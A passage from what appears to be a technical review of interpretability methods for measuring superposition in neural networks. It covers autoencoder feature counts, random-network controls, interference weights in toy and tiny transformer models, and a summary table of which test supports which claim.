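Five features need α² ≈ 1.4 and a bias of about −0.4, while 100 features need α² ≈ 507 and a bias of about −506. Tight packing therefore requires large weights and large negative biases, a combination found mostly in the first quarter of the layers of the Pythia models. This evidence is only suggestive, because the construction stores features and gives each its own readout neuron. The test also transfers badly to sparse models, where the absence of this pattern would mean little. The Sparse Transformer's MLP layers have no biases, because TopK removes the weak activations, and the weight-sparse models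 have few nonzero biases.

### Counting features with an autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder gives a list of candidate features that does not come from the neurons. Its length is a poor count, because whoever trains the autoencoder chooses it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, instead count effective features. They calculate each learned feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and then

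F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

If four features have equal shares of the activation, the effective number of features, F, is 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, F is about 2.6. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, so a value above 1 means there are more effective features than neurons.

In a check of the method on 100 toy networks that squeezed 20 features into five neurons, the autoencoder-based values had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated from the networks' own weights. Small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence served as a kind of negative control, because the features of these tasks are not sparse. Compressing these transformers raised the measure only to about 1, and further compression damaged performance instead.

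The count still depends on the autoencoder's settings. In a network with 64 neurons, it levelled off as the autoencoder grew, provided the sparsity penalty was strong enough. Under a weak penalty it kept rising as the autoencoder split features into finer pieces. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical settings. A sparse model and a dense one could be compared this way, but a value of 1.5 for a single model would not establish superposition.

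The number of features per neuron also depends on which neurons are counted. The reported count for one layer of Pythia-70M is about 10,000 effective features, or 20 per neuron. That ratio implies roughly 500 neurons, which is close to the layer's output width of 512 but far below its 2,048 MLP neurons. Dividing by the number of MLP neurons would give about five features per neuron.

A more basic problem is that F gives little weight to rare features, which are the best candidates for superposition. Suppose 100 common features share 99% of the activation equally and 10,000 rare ones share the other 1% equally. F is then about 111, so a layer of 200 neurons would appear to have more neurons than features, even though it represents 10,100 features.

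The learned features may also be the wrong ones. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two kinds of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the directions. A third kind recovered 99.9% of the directions in an appendix experiment, but good reconstruction does not show whether an autoencoder has found the right ones.

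### What a random network can imitate

An autoencoder's features can have clear descriptions even if the model didn't learn them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its state before training and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size.

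One study scored descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder with a test similar to AutoInterp. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the features of random networks scored about as well as those of trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in another control, where every occurrence of a token received a fresh random vector. The scores therefore depend on consistent structure in the input, which can persist even in an untrained network.

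Features from random networks tended to respond to one token or a few at every depth, while the later layers of trained models had features that responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this range with the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens, which they consider only a rough sign of abstractness.

They also offer a toy model of how superposition could pass through a random network. If the input is x = Dz, where z holds many sparse features and D maps them into fewer dimensions, a linear layer W outputs Wx = (WD)z, which contains the same sparse features along new directions. To test a nonlinear network, they put three sparse features into two dimensions and passed them through a random two-layer ReLU network. The points still lay along three arms, with fewer points between the arms than before.

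In larger tests, autoencoders could also sparsely describe the outputs of random networks when the inputs were Gaussian noise. Random networks may therefore create some of this sparse structure as well as preserve structure already in their inputs, and Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect explains their results on language.

Anyone who fits an autoencoder to a sparse model should also fit one to a random model with the same sparsity. For a TopK model, the random model would have random weights and the same number of active neurons. For a weight-sparse model, two random versions would be useful. One would shuffle the values of the nonzero weights but keep their positions, to test whether the values matter. The other would move the connections but keep each neuron's fan-in, to test whether the wiring matters. Features are good evidence of something learned only if the trained model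 has them and both random versions lack them.

Comparing trained and random models gives a much clearer result when the correct answer is known. Shi and colleagues cite autoencoders trained on a chess-playing transformer, whose features reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for a random transformer. But an early layer's score fell from 0.52 to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares, which are easy to guess.

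### Unwanted connections between features

Even if a researcher has found the correct features, the connections between them can still be misleading, because features that share dimensions also share the weights that read and write those dimensions. The virtual weight from one feature to another measures how much the vector the first writes to the residual stream overlaps with the vector the second reads. Some virtual weights, called interference weights, exist only because the stream has too few dimensions to keep all the features apart.

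*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) reinterprets the toy network that compresses features and reconstructs them, treating each feature as a tiny circuit that copies an input to its output. With 100 features and 20 dimensions, there are 10,000 virtual weights, but only the 100 that link a feature to itself should be nonzero. If all the feature directions have length one, the other 9,900 must have a typical size of at least 0.2.

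The note defines interference in two ways. In the first, interference is the observed weights minus the weights of an ideal network without superposition, which nobody has for a language model. In the second, a virtual weight counts as interference if removing it does not increase the loss.

Training the toy network twice from different random starting points also helps to separate useful weights from interference weights. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the interference weights became more structured but still did not fully match between the networks.

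In a second toy model, 128 features passed through 16 dimensions and each output could depend on several inputs. Many interference weights were as large as useful ones, so a weight's size alone does not reliably show whether it is useful. Olah and colleagues present all these results as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in them.

Their note also describes a case that a search for interference would miss. If two features form an opposite pair and both have to be doubled, a single weight of 2 can double both. Removing that weight raises the loss because it is useful to both features. Sharing weights in this way is especially useful in a network with few nonzero weights.

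### Measuring interference in a trained transformer

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) applies the loss-based definition to a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. The researchers re-expressed its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out all of the about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output scores.

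They measured two properties of these weights. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that feeds a token's output score, it is approximately

½ w² × the average of s² p(1 − p),

where s is the activation of the weight's source and p is the probability the model gives the token. With w = 1 and s = 1, the value is 0.125 if p is one half and about 0.00005 if p is 0.0001. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it promotes a token that other parts of the model have ruled out. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so it is negative for harmful weights.

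For example, after the token "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the largest virtual weight on the direct path to the output promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. The harm is small because the weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token.

Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats per token, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss much more. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, while the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

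Even so, much of the network remained. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% never had any effect. The 47.6% is a loose estimate because many effects were too small for their sign to be certain, but the share was still in the tens of percent among clear cases. That means tens of millions of helpful virtual weights in a model with 2.9 million parameters. However, the researchers estimate that 2.4% of the virtual weights could account for 90% of the helpfulness.

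The researchers suspect that tokens and transcoder features are not the best units and that the same computation would look sparser in a better basis. Their transcoder had some polysemantic features, and the researchers left its reconstruction error out of the scoring. So the large number of helpful weights does not by itself measure superposition.

### What sparse weights should change

The neurons of a weight-sparse network are a natural choice of units. In the earlier random-wiring example, with 4,000 channels and four nonzero weights on each side, more than 99% of the virtual weights between neurons in two layers are exactly zero.

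If the neurons are the features and do not share channels for unrelated purposes, most of the remaining virtual weights should be helpful. Large ones should usually be effective, and removing even a modest fraction should raise the loss. Pruning 70% with almost no increase in loss would be surprising.

If neurons share channels, harmful virtual weights would cluster on particular channels, and the neurons that write to those channels would respond to unrelated things. For example, with four neurons per channel, an average of 16 neurons write to each channel and 16 read from it, so 32 real weights create 256 virtual ones. If each reader needs only one of the writers, 240 of the 256 are unwanted.

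A few useless weights would not show that superposition remains, because the required minimum of four nonzero weights per neuron may preserve some that do nothing. The test also assumes that neurons are the right units. If each feature is spread across three neurons, every connection between neurons could be helpful while the features still interfere. Repeating the measurement with transcoder features would address this, but it would bring back doubts about whether those features are real.

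### Which test bears on which claim

Researchers need a list of functions to check in order to measure how many a layer computes, because feature counts and interference weights don't measure this. The list is known for toy networks, and compound words are a reasonable substitute in a language model. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* explains that compound words suit superposition especially well because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so two of them never interfere by being present together.

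The table also includes four tests from earlier work: judging neurons on weak as well as strong activations, making activations binary, replacing one layer's write to a channel with a rescaled copy of another layer's, and restoring removed nodes at random or adversarially. "None known" means there is no known published run of the test on a model trained to be sparse.

| Test | More features than neurons? | More functions than neurons? | Are the features in use not single neurons? | Run on a model trained to be sparse? |
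|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons against random mixtures | No | No | Partly: shows whether neurons matter, not whether one is enough | None known |
| Counting autoencoder features | Yes, if the features are real | No | No | Partly: recovery of known vectors in the Sparse Transformer, but no count |
| Random-network control | Checks the count | No | Checks interpretability scores | None known |
| Effectiveness and helpfulness of virtual weights | Indirectly, through interference | No | Only by comparing different units | None known |
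| Error on each function in a known list | Yes, if later layers use the outputs | Yes, with the same condition | No | None known |
| Weak and strong activations | No | No | Yes, for one neuron at a time | Partly: examples from the Sparse Transformer |
| Binary activations | No | No | Partly: finds meaning in magnitudes | Yes, by Gao and colleagues |
| Rescaled copy of another layer's write | Partly: looks for a second signal in one channel | No | Partly | Yes, by Gao and colleagues |
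| Random or adversarial restoring of nodes | No | No | Partly: checks whether a group of nodes is enough | None known |
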